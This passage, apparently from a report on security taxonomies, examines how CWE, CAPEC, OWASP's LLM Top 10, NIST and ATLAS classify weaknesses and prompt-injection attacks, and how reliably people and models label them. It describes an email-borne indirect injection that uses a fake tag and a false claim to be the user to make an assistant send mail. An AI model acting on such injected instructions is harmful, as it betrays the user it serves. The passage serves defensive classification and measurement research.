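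Vague names made this worse, because some people chose an entry by its name alone, even when the description clearly did not fit. CWE-247 concerned reliance on a single function, getlogin(), but its name, "Often Misused: Authentication", suggested any problem with logging in. The editors meant CWE-590 to cover programs that try to release memory that was never on the heap, the region from which programs request memory as they run. Its name, "Improperly Freeing Heap Memory", had at least five readings, including releasing memory twice and releasing it too early. They renamed it "Free of Invalid Pointer Not on the Heap", and its name has since changed again.

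The groups were also incomplete. The "Web Problems" category omitted cross-site scripting, one of the best-known web flaws, so anyone who browsed the category would have missed it. The category did include HTTP request smuggling, in which two servers interpret the boundary between requests differently, but that flaw appeared nowhere else in the hierarchy.

### How MITRE repaired the catalogue

MITRE stopped using one hierarchy for all CWE users. It kept the familiar categories in a view for developers, CWE-699, and built a second view, CWE-1000, for research. The research view groups weaknesses by what the software does wrong and to what kind of resource, regardless of programming language, technology, frequency, impact or remedy.

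Christey shows how the editors placed an entry in the research view. CWE-8 concerns a J2EE setting that lets remote computers reach a data object called an entity bean. J2EE is a framework for business software written in Java, and the entry's only parent was a category for J2EE problems. The editors restated the error as allowing wider access than intended to an entity bean, and then to any resource. The second description matched an existing entry, CWE-668, "Exposure of Resource to Wrong Sphere", which became the natural parent.

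This work depended on CWE's levels of abstraction. A Pillar is a root of the hierarchy. Below it, a Class is very general, a Base has enough detail to suggest how to detect or prevent the weakness, and a Variant is tied to a particular language, technology or resource. CWE-8 is a Variant and CWE-668 is a Class, so the editors could see that a Base was probably missing between them. In 2008 the levels had no formal definitions. MITRE now describes them by how many of five dimensions (behaviour, property, technology, language and resource) an entry typically specifies. A Class specifies one or two, a Base two or three, and a Variant three to five. These ranges overlap, so assigning a level still takes some judgement.

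The editors also found that some entries described several errors at once. They called a sequence in which each error leads to the next a chain, and a set of errors that must all be present together a composite. In the C programming language, for example, text ends with a null character, a byte with the value zero. A program may miscalculate where the text ends (CWE-682) and so fail to put the null character in the right place (CWE-170). It may then read or write beyond the memory set aside for the text (CWE-119). All three labels are correct, and the chain records how the errors are related.

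After separating the links of this chain, the editors noticed a duplicate. CWE-132, "Miscalculated Null Termination", had been under incorrect calculation, while CWE-170, "Improper Null Termination", was in a distant category for special characters. Sorting the two entries by behaviour and resource put them in the same place. The new arrangement also exposed gaps. CWE-118 covered bad access to any indexed resource, but its only child was about memory, so the editors asked about other indexed resources, such as files.

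Chains and composites partly solve the problem that Bishop and Bailey found with xterm, because they let a catalogue link several correct labels instead of choosing between them. They leave some cases unsettled, such as CWE-568, which concerns a Java method that skips a required clean-up step. It has two parents, failure to follow a specification and improper release of a resource, and Christey thought it could be either a composite or a chain. Christey suspected that such cases came from differences of perspective, but the team had no time to investigate before version 1.0.

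MITRE has never reused a CWE number to tidy the catalogue. The numbers are serial and have no meaning of their own, so an entry can keep its number when it gets a new parent or name. When MITRE drops an entry, it marks it as deprecated and leaves the page in place, much as taxonomists keep an abandoned name as a synonym. CWE-132, for example, is deprecated and directs readers to CWE-170.

MITRE also tries to prevent bad labels. Alec Summers, who leads the project, announced that every entry's page would show whether people may use it for mapping, which means assigning a CWE label to a particular vulnerability. MITRE approves some entries, discourages others and prohibits the rest. It prohibits views, for example, because a view arranges weaknesses and cannot itself cause a vulnerability.

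MITRE continued these repairs in version 5.0. It renamed "categories" as "groupings" because people kept confusing them with Classes. The new version also lets editors record the dimensions on which two related entries differ, and adds an "Overlaps" relation for the uncommon cases where entries cover some of the same weaknesses. Minimal overlap was the ideal for the research view in 2008, and some overlap remains eighteen years later.

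### CAPEC

CWE describes what is wrong with the software. The US Department of Homeland Security launched CAPEC in 2007 to describe what attackers do, and MITRE runs it. Each attack pattern lists the CWE weaknesses it exploits, so a reader can move from the pattern for SQL injection, CAPEC-66, to the matching weakness, CWE-89. A pattern can list several weaknesses, and several patterns can list the same weakness.

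CAPEC has two main views. "Mechanisms of Attack" groups patterns by how they work, under nine headings such as "Inject Unexpected Items" and "Engage in Deceptive Interactions". "Domains of Attack" groups the same patterns by field, such as software, hardware, supply chain or social engineering. The email attack could go in more than one category in either view. It fits both headings above, because it injects an unexpected instruction and deceives the model with a fake tag and a claim to be the user. By domain, it could go under software or social engineering, depending on whether one thinks a model can be a victim of social engineering.

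MITRE has revised CAPEC much less than CWE in recent years. CAPEC 3.9 came out in January 2023 without an entry for prompt injection, and no new version followed in the next two years, as such attacks were becoming common. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a guide to the latest OWASP list by the security company Invicti, lists the nine outside frameworks to which OWASP mapped its risks, which include CWE and ATLAS but not CAPEC.

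### Unused entries and imprecise definitions

Some critics think MITRE does too much to CWE. In February 2025 the security blogger Jericho, in *Has CWE Jumped the Shark?*, reported that 265 of 965 CWE numbers, or 27%, had never been attached to a vulnerability in the data Jericho checked. Jericho argued that the number of flaw types is limited, that new ones are now rare, and that the US government should cut the project's budget or end it and let another programme do the remaining work. For example, Jericho wanted MITRE to clarify or discontinue CWE-33, a version of path traversal (escaping from a permitted folder) that uses four dots where attackers normally need two.

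The figure measures only how CWE is used to label reported vulnerabilities. Martin and colleagues also wanted a list for comparing code-checking tools, and a tool can warn about a weakness that never appears in a vulnerability report. About sixty of the 265 unused numbers fall between 1041 and 1127, a range that includes "Excessive Code Complexity" and "Source Code File with Excessive Number of Lines of Code". Few people would report either as a vulnerability. Jericho also acknowledged that many vulnerabilities have no CWE label. Still, unused entries make the right label harder to find, even if they are correct.

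MITRE does not appear to have replied directly. In a MITRE article that predates Jericho's post, Christey (now Christey Coley) gave its general position: "Every new language, framework, or technology introduces new weaknesses". The revisions in version 5.0 suggest that MITRE prefers to clarify entries rather than remove them. Jericho discussed four older entries in detail (CWE-5, CWE-33, CWE-62 and CWE-333), and the change report shows that MITRE altered the descriptions of all four and deprecated none.

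Irena Bojanova of NIST argued in a 2024 NIST publication that CWE's prose definitions are imprecise and that its entries overlap and leave gaps. Bojanova's Bugs Framework describes a vulnerability as a chain of operations. A bug, such as declaring a variable with the wrong data type, makes one operation go wrong. The resulting error becomes the input to the next operation, and so on until the final error, which an attacker can exploit.

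Bojanova's *BF–Based Vulnerability Classifications* proposes grouping vulnerabilities described in this way by root cause, by final error, by the whole chain, or even by the number of weaknesses in the chain, so nobody has to decide in advance which of these is the real basis of division. The approach needs more information than a CWE label because somebody has to trace the chain back to the original bug. That may be impossible for the email attack, since no line of code contains the mistake that makes the model follow a stranger's instructions, although Bojanova includes AI systems in the framework's scope.

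CWE has moved somewhat closer to the Bugs Framework. It has recorded chains since 2008, and the "dimensions" added in version 5.0 make explicit what each entry is about. MITRE also lists Bojanova as a member of a working group that helped write a hardware entry for that version, so there is some cooperation between the two projects as well as rivalry.

### How CWE took in prompt injection

MITRE first treated prompt injection as an example of command injection (CWE-77), in which an attacker's input changes a command that a program sends to another component. It added the example in version 4.15, in July 2024. According to MITRE's announcement, the same release added CWE-1426, which covers products that fail to check a generative model's output. MITRE gave prompt injection its own entry, CWE-1427, in version 4.16 on 19 November 2024. Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian had proposed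 the entry in June, and an AI working group commented on it before release.

MITRE's *CWE-1427* is officially named "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting". It covers products that build prompts from outside data in a way that the model fails to distinguish the user's input from the developer's directives. MITRE lists "prompt injection" only as an alternative term and calls it attack-oriented. The official name follows the lesson of 2008 that a name should describe the weakness, though most people who search for the entry will probably know only the attack.

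CWE-1427 is a Base entry whose parent is CWE-77. This placement implies that prompt injection is a kind of command injection, which developers prevent by neutralising special characters. MITRE rates sanitising the input as a highly effective mitigation, but acknowledges in the same entry that a model often cannot tell malicious instructions from legitimate ones. David C's comparison with SQL injection suggests that the second statement is closer to the truth. Stripping out tags would disrupt the email attack, but an instruction in ordinary words contains no special characters to remove. If researchers come to agree with David C, MITRE may have to move the entry to a different parent.

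The boundary of CWE-1427 is also unsettled. MITRE advises that indirect injection and jailbreaking might need a different CWE, because the root cause might be a different weakness. The email attack is an indirect injection, so it has no certain place in the catalogue. The assistant's freedom to send mail without asking is easier to label, since it could be CWE-862, "Missing Authorization", or CWE-250, "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges", for which MITRE gives "Excessive Agency" as an alternative term. A composite of CWE-1427 and one of these would describe the case fairly well, because the attack needs both weaknesses.

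MITRE added another AI entry to CWE in September 2025, on badly chosen model settings. In April 2026 it added a view called *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, which contains 17 of the 944 weaknesses then in CWE. Only four of the 17 are specific to AI, and the other 13 are ordinary software weaknesses that often occur in AI products. MITRE notes in the view that it is still hard to distinguish common AI attacks from the weaknesses they exploit, and that much recent research has focused on the attacks.

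People were slow to use the new label. Jericho counted CWE-1427 among the unused entries and found this puzzling, given how common prompt injection had become. But GCVE's *CWE-1427* page, part of a public vulnerability database, lists an earlier use. A record published on 13 February 2025, eight days before Jericho's post, applied the label to a flaw that let an attacker steal the contents of private issues from GitLab, a platform for software projects. By about August 2026, GCVE listed 19 records with the label. For comparison, the dataset for MITRE's 2025 ranking of dangerous weaknesses held roughly 39,000 vulnerabilities.

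Even this small set may contain a mistake. vuln.today's *CWE-1427* page lists a flaw in building-control software that makes the program load an attacker's file instead of the right one. The flaw doesn't involve a language model. The intended label was probably CWE-427, which covers exactly this problem, and somebody seems to have typed an extra digit. Permanent numbers keep their meaning, but readers can't tell from the number alone when the wrong one has been used.

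### How the LLM lists changed between editions

OWASP numbers its LLM risks by rank, so an entry's identifier changes when opinions about its importance change. OWASP published the first full edition in August 2023. It announced the 2025 edition on 19 November 2024, the day CWE-1427 came out (OWASP, 2024), and published the third in August 2026 (OWASP, 2026). The table traces the ten entries of the 2025 edition back to the first edition and forward to the third. The last column relies on Invicti's entry-by-entry account.

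| Entry in 2025 | 2023 rank | 2025 rank | 2026 rank | Change of scope in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | 1 | Adds images and sound, stored memory, and agents |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 6 | 2 | 2 | None reported |
| Supply chain | 5 | 3 | 4 | Adds misplaced trust in model artefacts |
| Data and model poisoning | 3, as training data poisoning | 4 | 5 | Adds subverted fine-tuning |
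| Improper output handling | 2, as insecure output handling | 5 | 10 | Adds terminals and automatic fetching of links |
| Excessive agency | 8 | 6 | 3 | None reported |
| System prompt leakage | None | 7 | 8 | Becomes "hidden context exposure" |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | None | 8 | 9 | None |
| Misinformation | 9, as overreliance | 9 | 7 | Adds wrong answers that set off actions |
| Unbounded consumption | 4, as model denial of service | 10 | 6 | Shifts from lost service to cost |

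OWASP folded two entries from 2023, insecure plugin design and model theft, into broader ones. Infosecurity Magazine says unbounded consumption includes stealing a model by cloning it, so that entry now covers much of what used to be two entries.

Observers disagree about how many entries were new in 2025. The Cyber Panel (2025), a blog, counts five, while Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* counts two (system prompt leakage, and vector and embedding weaknesses). The blog is wrong about excessive agency, which was already on the 2023 list. The other two differences are matters of judgement. Misinformation, for example, could count as a new entry, because it is a model's mistake and overreliance is a user's, or as overreliance renamed. A change log that stated which old entry each new one replaced would settle such questions.

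The most significant change of 2026 was the deliberate widening of system prompt leakage, which covered only the developer's standing instructions, into hidden context exposure. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, the new category also covers descriptions of the model's tools, policy texts and other material not meant for users. Because the category is wider, an organisation that recorded more cases in 2026 than in 2025 could not conclude from the totals alone that the problem had grown.

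OWASP's ranking gives three-quarters of the weight to a vote among practitioners and one-quarter to incident data. OWASP gathered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and could classify 6,639 of them. On the incident data alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten. OWASP's explanation is that teams defend hard against injection, so fewer clean exploits become public. That may be true, but the count also depends on how the databases label their records, and few are labelled CWE-1427, so a low count is weak evidence either way.

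NIST and ATLAS changed their wording but kept more of their structure. NIST's January 2024 edition called attacks through the user's own messages "direct prompt injection". The 2025 edition calls them "direct prompting attacks" and, in its section headings, uses "injection" only for the indirect kind. It also renamed the attacker goal of "abuse" to "misuse" and gave each type of attack an identifier. The 2024 entries have to be matched to the 2025 ones by reading them, but later editions can refer to the identifiers.

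ATLAS began in 2020 as a matrix of attacks on machine learning and added techniques for LLMs in 2023. These included prompt injection, divided into direct and indirect forms, and "LLM meta prompt extraction". ATLAS later renamed the extraction technique "Extract LLM System Prompt" but kept its identifier, AML.T0056, so reports that cite the identifier remain correct. OWASP changed both the name and the number of its nearest equivalent in 2026, so a report that cites "LLM07" is ambiguous unless it gives the year.

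To guard against such drift, OWASP's 2026 edition puts its links to the nine outside frameworks in an appendix that states which version of each it used. CWE 5.0 came out less than three months later and changed many names and relationships, but readers can still look up the version OWASP used.

### A measure of stability

These comparisons would be easier with a number. One simple measure of stability is the share of entries that keep their identifier, meaning and parent from one release to the next:

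S = K / N

Here N is the number of entries in the older release, and K is the number of those entries that are unchanged in all three respects in the newer release. New entries do not affect the score, because adding an entry need not change old labels.

MITRE's change reports come close to giving K. MITRE calls a change "important" if it affects an entry's name, description or relationships. In *Differences between Version 2.4 and Version 2.5*, 57 of the older release's 920 entries have important changes, so K is 863 and S is 863/920, or about 94%. The table adds figures from *Differences between 1.0.1 and 1.1* and *Differences between Version 1.9 and Version 1.10*, and from a hand count of the changes in version 5.0.

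| Releases of CWE | Entries in older release | Important changes | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0.1 to 1.1 | 735 | 115 | 84% |
| 1.9 to 1.10 | 821 | 57 | 93% |
| 2.4 to 2.5 | 920 | 57 | 94% |
| 4.20 to 5.0 | 1,450 | About 630 | About 57% |

In the first three rows, the catalogue seems to settle down after the repairs of 2008. The last row shows much more change, though much of it is probably rewording. About 400 of the 630 entries changed only in their descriptions. If none of those changes altered the meaning, S would be about 84%. Several of the roughly fifty renamed entries only lost a nickname. For example, "Improper Neutralization of Special Elements used in a Command ('Command Injection')" lost the part in parentheses. Christey had put common nicknames in the names in 2008 to help ordinary users.

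Counting relationship changes also exaggerates how much changed, because MITRE flags both ends of a link. If a weakness gains a child, the report marks the parent as changed even though its own place in the hierarchy is the same. The true value of S for version 5.0 is therefore likely to be well above 57%, but nobody can say how far above without comparing the old and new descriptions. Three entries did stop being current labels, including CWE-613, "Insufficient Session Expiration". The page for CWE-613 still exists, but somebody has to decide which current label fits the flaw in each old record that cites it.

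The measure can also miss a change. If MITRE added a separate entry for indirect prompt injection next to CWE-1427 without rewording CWE-1427, the older entry would count as stable because its number, description and parent would be the same. But people who had been using it for cases like the email attack would switch to the new entry, and the number of records under CWE-1427 would fall.

Scores for different intervals are hard to compare. If ten successive releases each change 7% of entries, the share changed by the end is 7% if the changes always affect the same entries, about 52% if they fall at random, and 70% if no entry changes twice. Publishing more often can make each release look stable, so a fair comparison should fix the period, perhaps at two years, and compare the first release with the last.

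Between the 2025 and 2026 editions of the OWASP list, S is 10%, much lower than for CWE. The list is flat, so entries have no parents that could change. Only prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure kept their numbers, and the scope of prompt injection grew, so only one of the ten entries kept both its number and its scope. But Real Python is also right that OWASP kept all ten categories, since each 2025 entry has a recognisable successor.

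Most of the gap comes from numbering by rank. If changes of number are ignored, three entries count as stable: sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency, and vector and embedding weaknesses. OWASP could get this improvement just by giving each risk a permanent number and publishing the rank separately. The other seven entries changed in scope, so permanent numbers would not make them stable. The comparison with CWE is rough because, with only ten entries, each change moves the score by ten percentage points.

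A high S can mean that a catalogue is not being updated. CAPEC would have scored 100% over the two years after version 3.9 because MITRE released no new version, yet it had no label for prompt injection. Anyone who reports S should therefore also report how many recent attacks fit no entry in the catalogue.

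## Do different people assign the same category?

People filing the same attack under different entries can make a catalogue's counts unreliable, even if its numbers and definitions never change. The misplaced CWE-1427 label on a flaw in building-control software was probably a typing mistake. Disagreement between careful people is harder to notice than an error like that, because each record looks sensible until someone else labels the same attack differently.

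Inter-coder reliability figures depend heavily on the measure used and on what the coders could see while they worked. Some of the figures published for LLM attacks mean less than they seem to, and one has little to do with agreement on categories.

### Agreement and chance

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of attacks to which two coders give the same label. However, coders sometimes agree by luck. If one category covers nearly every attack, two people could label without reading anything and still match most of the time. Cohen's kappa, designed for two coders, corrects for this:

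κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement. The chance agreement, pₑ, is how often the coders would agree if each assigned labels at random, in the proportions that coder actually used. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement equal to chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

Suppose two coders read two samples of 100 prompts each and decide whether each prompt contains a persona. In each sample they disagree about ten prompts. Five of these are prompts where only the first coder finds a persona, and five are prompts where only the second does.

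| | Sample with many personas | Balanced sample |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "persona" | 85 | 45 |
| Both say "no persona" | 5 | 45 |
| Disagreements | 10 | 10 |
| Prompts each coder calls "persona" | 90 | 50 |
| Observed agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Chance agreement | 0.90² + 0.10² = 0.82 | 0.50² + 0.50² = 0.50 |
| Kappa | 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44 | 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80 |

Random labelling would produce 18 disagreements in the first sample and 50 in the second, so ten disagreements is modestly better than chance in the first and much better in the second. The first sample also provides little evidence that the coders can recognise a prompt without a persona, because they agreed on only five of the 15 prompts that at least one of them labelled that way.

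Kappa can also be low for accurate coders when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose two coders judge whether prompts contain a persona, and each is right 95% of the time, with independent mistakes. They will agree on about 90.5% of prompts however many contain a persona. But their kappa will be about 0.81 if half the prompts contain one, and 0.61 if nine in ten do. Kappas from different samples are therefore hard to compare unless the researchers also report how common each label was. Nearly every injection in PIAtlas counts as instruction manipulation, for example, so kappa for that category could be low even if coders rarely disagreed.

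Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to several coders. For each attack, it takes the share of coder pairs that agree, then averages these shares over all attacks. It estimates chance agreement from how often the whole group used each label.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha still works when some coders have skipped some attacks. It also lets researchers treat some disagreements as worse than others. If the categories form a tree, for example, they could count confusing two leaves on the same branch as half as serious as confusing two on different branches.

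Many papers translate these numbers into words with a scale from 1977, on which 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" agreement. The boundaries are only conventions, and they don't reflect how serious the consequences of a wrong label are.

### When an attack can have several labels

Ordinary kappa treats two answers as either the same or different, which is too crude when coders assign sets of labels. Suppose one coder gives the email attack its three PIAtlas labels (structural spoofing, social engineering and instruction manipulation) and another leaves out social engineering. They disagree, but much less than two coders with no label in common. The agreement score for this attack depends on the measure.

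| Measure | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | The sets differ | 0 |
| Jaccard | 2 shared labels out of 3 used | 0.67 |
| MASI | Jaccard × 2/3, because one set contains the other | 0.44 |
| F1 | 2 × 2 / (3 + 2) | 0.80 |

MASI ("measuring agreement on set-valued items") multiplies the Jaccard score by 1 if the sets are identical, by 2/3 if one contains the other, and by 1/3 if they overlap but each has a label that the other lacks. It therefore reduces the score less when a coder only omits a label than when a coder chooses a different one. Researchers can use 1 − MASI as the measure of disagreement in Krippendorff's alpha to correct for chance agreement on sets.

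F1 is common in machine learning, where one set of labels usually serves as the answer key. It is twice the number of shared labels divided by the total number of labels in the two sets. Micro-F1 pools the labels from all records first, so common labels dominate it. For example, if 100 records all contain instruction manipulation and 20 of them also contain structural spoofing, a labeller who finds every case of instruction manipulation but misses every case of spoofing gets a micro-F1 of 200/220, or 0.91. The average of the separate F1 scores for the two labels would be 0.50.

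Damianakis and Psounis used a language model to label their attack templates. To check its labels, one of them labelled 300 records without seeing the model's answers. Against those labels, the model's micro-F1 was 0.97 for the six classes and 0.92 for the finer techniques. The model also had to justify every label by citing the words behind it.

These are good results for the labelling model, and they are more convincing because the author had not seen its answers. But the comparison shows only that the model applies the definitions much as one of their authors does. Outsiders have only the text of a definition, without an author's memory of the discussions behind it. Damianakis and Psounis acknowledge that one annotator is not enough to measure inter-annotator reliability. Because micro-F1 gives so much weight to common labels, the scores for rare classes matter more than the overall 0.97.

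### Agreement between people

Iyer and colleagues had two experts independently sort 115 attacks into the 507 leaves of the tree. The experts chose the same leaf for 70.4% of the attacks, with a kappa of 0.70. When Iyer and colleagues converted the leaves to cells of the 24-cell grid, agreement rose to 86.1% and kappa to 0.84. Kappa is close to percent agreement at the leaf level because two people are unlikely to pick the same leaf out of hundreds by chance.

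Most disagreements were about how specific the label should be. In 29 of the 34 cases where the experts' leaves differed, one expert had accepted the label proposed by the team's language model, and the other had chosen a more specific leaf nearby. Requiring coders to use the most specific leaf that fits would probably settle many of these cases. Eighteen of the 34 disagreements did not affect the grid, because both leaves belonged to the same cell.

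The other 16 disagreements are more troubling. In nine, the experts agreed on the attacker's target but not on the defence the attack bypasses. In the other seven, they disagreed on the target. Twelve of the 16 remained after discussion, which suggests that the boundaries between categories are unclear and that carelessness was not the main cause.

The figures probably overstate how well people would agree without help, because both experts could apparently see the model's label. Iyer and colleagues report that one expert accepted 92% of the model's labels and the other 72%. If those rates apply to the 115 attacks, both experts accepted the model's leaf in at least 72 of the 81 cases where they agreed. People often accept a plausible suggestion, so two experts who see the same one are likely to agree more than two who see none. Kappa doesn't correct for this, because it only accounts for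 chance agreement.

Iyer and colleagues chose not to report a kappa for whether the experts accepted or rejected the model's labels. They explain that kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly all the answers are "accept", as in the sample with many personas. That concern is fair, but the experts' acceptance rates of 92% and 72% also show real disagreement, since they must have differed on at least 20% of the labels. Kappa could not have been higher than about 0.37 with those rates.

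The experts also had an easier job than many users of a classification would, because they were sorting attacks that papers had already named and described. Someone who finds the email attack in a mailbox has only its text and must work out what it does before choosing a category.

Maple and colleagues expect annotators using the MLCommons jailbreak taxonomy to agree often because the rules allow only one leaf per prompt. They base this on the design of the tree and cite no measurement of agreement where they set out the rule. The rule guarantees only that each annotator gives one answer. Two annotators could both follow it and still label an encoded persona prompt differently, one as encoding abuse and the other as overt carriers.

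Other parts of the design should help more. Each leaf has cues for what to include and exclude, and at least one standard example. Setting aside prompts with no dominant technique should also reduce disputes, but coders must then agree on which prompts those are. A study that measured agreement only on the remaining prompts would miss disagreements about which ones to set aside.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, October 2026) used the same tree, with its 17 leaves unchanged, to test eight models. The team assigned each of the benchmark's twelve attacks to the leaf of its dominant mechanism, and every prompt produced with an attack takes that attack's label. A single labelling mistake would therefore put all the results for one attack in the wrong category. Outsiders cannot check the labels because MLCommons keeps the attacks secret, partly to stop developers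 from training their models on them, but authorised auditors can see the full records.

Maple and colleagues also mention "higher-than-expected agreement among human raters" in the v1.0 benchmark, but this appears to concern whether a model's response was harmful. The same is true of the agreement study in *JailMeter* (2026), which used Fleiss' kappa to compare three annotators on 100 responses. Jailbreak research often requires people to grade responses, so readers can easily mistake its agreement figures for evidence about attack categories. But people can agree that a response explains how to make a weapon and still disagree about which technique produced it.

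### Comparison with older security labels

Security analysts face a similar problem when they rate software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each flaw a severity from 0 to 10. Version 3 derives the score from eight multiple-choice questions, such as whether an attacker needs the victim to click on something. The 2023 study *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* surveyed 196 CVSS users and found that they answered some of the questions inconsistently, even for very common types of flaw. In a follow-up survey, 59 of the users rated the same flaws again, and 68% of them changed their severity ratings.

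The follow-up shows that one person's labels can change even when the definitions and the flaw stay the same. If each coder labels a flaw only once, researchers cannot distinguish this inconsistency from a lasting difference of opinion. Clearer instructions or more time may help coders who contradict themselves, but coders who are each consistent and still disagree with one another probably understand the definitions differently.

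Analysts assigning CWE labels choose from hundreds of entries at several levels of abstraction. One analyst may pick a parent entry and another its child, which is a much smaller disagreement than picking two unrelated weaknesses. Percent agreement counts both cases as complete disagreement, so a version of Krippendorff's alpha that weights disagreements by distance in the hierarchy would suit CWE better.

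The US National Vulnerability Database, run by NIST, can show two CWE labels for the same flaw, one from the organisation that published the record and one from a NIST analyst. These pairs offer some evidence of how people label flaws in their ordinary work, often from a short description and with little time. But the analyst can usually see the first label, so the two are not independent, and comparing them would raise the same doubt as the study by Iyer and colleagues.

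Designers of attack classifications could copy CVSS by using separate questions instead of a single label, which would let them see where people disagree and not only that they do. For example, coders could answer separately whether the text imitates a trusted format, whether it claims authority in prose, and whether it hides any words. Bishop and Krsul recommended yes-or-no questions for logical reasons, and such questions are also easier to test on coders.

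### Agreement between models

Labelling thousands of attacks by hand is slow, so researchers often have language models do it. They can measure agreement between runs of one model or between different models, but neither measurement shows how well people would agree.

Agreement between runs shows how much a model's labels vary by chance. Researchers can remove most of this variation by setting the temperature to zero, as Iyer and colleagues did when they extracted attacks from papers. But the model can still make the same mistake every time. Rewording the instructions or reordering the categories is a harder test, because a label that depends on such details gives little information about the attack.

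Agreement between models shows whether the results depend on which model did the labelling. Iyer and colleagues labelled the attacks with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, then gave 200 of them to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with the same instructions. The table compares the two models with the two experts. Iyer and colleagues did not state the experts' agreement on rows, but it follows from their account of the disagreements.

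| Level | Number of categories | Two experts, 115 attacks | Two models, 200 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row (target) | 4 | 93.9% | 94.5% |
| Cell (target and defence) | 24 | 86.1% | 80.5% |
| Leaf | 507 | 70.4% | 63.0% |

The models seem less consistent than the experts at the finer levels, but they classified different samples, and the experts were given a suggested label they could accept. Maple and colleagues warn in the v1.0 paper against comparing reliability across exercises with different items, reviewers and instructions, and that warning applies here.

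Both pairs agreed well about what the attacker wants and less well about which defence the attack bypasses. The models most often confused persuasion with obfuscation, followed by instructional attacks with obfuscation. This pattern would be expected if several defences could have stopped the same attack. This much disagreement should not change the audit's main conclusion that benchmarks ignore whole rows and columns of the grid, but it might make the exact number of attacks in one cell unreliable.

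Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026) report much lower agreement among models, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.053. Six models sorted 125 harmful requests into 14 categories of cyberattack, such as phishing or malware, and the majority decided each label. The categories describe what the attacker wants, so the study doesn't measure whether labellers can agree on techniques.

Hossain and colleagues recorded only whether each model agreed with the majority label and calculated the kappa of 0.053 from those yes-or-no answers, so it does not measure agreement on the categories either. Suppose exactly five of the six models choose the majority label on every request, which most people would call good agreement. Then 10 of the 15 pairs of models match, a share of 0.67, but chance agreement is (5/6)² + (1/6)² = 0.72, so kappa is −0.20. If all six models always agreed, kappa would be undefined, because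 every answer would be "yes". This kappa mainly measures whether dissent is concentrated on certain requests.

Hossain and colleagues also give a kappa for each category, ranging from 0.37 for malware to 0.80 for backdoor implantation (installing a secret way into a system). They describe these as using the same yes-or-no answers, but the numbers fit a different calculation, in which each model either puts a request in the category or does not. By that calculation, kappa is about 0.80 when a category contains only one request, put there by five of the six models. The published counts suggest that this happened with backdoor implantation, because five of the models each assigned it to about 912 prompts, the number made from one request. If so, its high kappa is very weak evidence that the category is clear.

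Hossain and colleagues then asked two human experts to label 300 prompts. The experts agreed with each other on 72.6% of them. The models' majority label matched one expert on 54.2% and the other on 64.8%. The table shows how much agreement varied between categories.

| Category | Kappa among six models | Two experts agreed | Models matched the experts, where both experts agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
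| Keylogging | 0.80 | 100% | 100% |
| Malware | 0.37 | 55.6% | 88.0% |
| Exploit kit delivery | 0.48 | 86.7% | 35.9% |
| Remote code execution | 0.65 | 36.4% | 25.0% |
| Social engineering | 0.60 | 29.5% | 38.5% |
| USB-based attack | 0.65 | 97.2% | 0% |

High agreement between the models was a poor guide to the experts' opinions. For USB-based attacks, the models had a "substantial" kappa and the experts agreed almost perfectly, but the models' label never matched either expert's. The counts suggest that all the prompts in this category came from two requests, so one or two misreadings could explain the result. For social engineering, the models agreed fairly well on prompts that the experts mostly disagreed about.

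Across all categories, the models' label matched the experts' on 71.1% of the prompts where both experts agreed. Hossain and colleagues conclude that unanimous models are a reliable substitute for human experts. But the 71.1% covers all prompts where the experts agreed, whether or not the models did, so it doesn't show how reliable unanimous models are. These prompts are probably the easier ones, and the models' label still differed from the experts' on almost three in ten of them.

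The six models' labels are also not independent of each other. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that models trained on similar data may share biases, and a majority vote cannot remove an error that most of the models make. One model has only 270 million parameters, while the others have 7 or 8 billion, so some of the disagreement may come from a weak labeller rather than unclear categories.

### Why reliable labels can still be wrong

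*JailMeter* treats high agreement among its three annotators as confirmation that "our definition of evaluation criterion is objective". Agreement shows that the annotators applied the criterion in the same way, but they would also have agreed about a clear criterion that measured the wrong thing.

The GCG algorithm produces meaningless strings that PIAtlas usually labels as obfuscation. Coders who know this should agree on the label almost every time, even though the strings may not work by hiding anything. Asking ten more coders would raise confidence in the label without providing any evidence about why the strings work.

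A clear convention can improve reliability while reducing validity. If coders had to label every encoded persona prompt as an encoding attack, they would agree more often on these prompts, but the label would be wrong for any model that complies because of the persona.

Low reliability limits validity. If each attack has exactly one correct leaf, at least one of Iyer and colleagues' experts was wrong in each of their 34 disagreements. Their average accuracy was therefore at most about 85%, and it could have been much lower if they sometimes made the same mistake.

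Random mistakes also make categories look more alike than they are. Suppose a defence stops 90% of the attacks in one category and 10% of those in another, and the categories are equally large. If coders put 15% of the attacks from each category in the other, the recorded rates become 78% and 22%. With more errors, a useful distinction could seem worthless. A study that finds no difference between two categories should therefore report how reliably coders can tell them apart.

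### An adequate study of agreement

An adequate study would start with at least three coders who did not help design the scheme. They should resemble its intended users, such as benchmark builders or incident responders, and work only from the published definitions and examples. If they need to ask the designers what a category means, the definition is incomplete, and the study should record the question.

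A test of agreement should use attacks that appeared after the designers fixed the definitions. Designers usually adjust definitions until they fit the attacks they have collected, so agreement on those attacks is likely to be higher than it would be on new ones. Coders should see the actual text of each attack, without a category suggested by a model or the name a paper gave the attack, and they should be able to answer "none of these" or "cannot tell".

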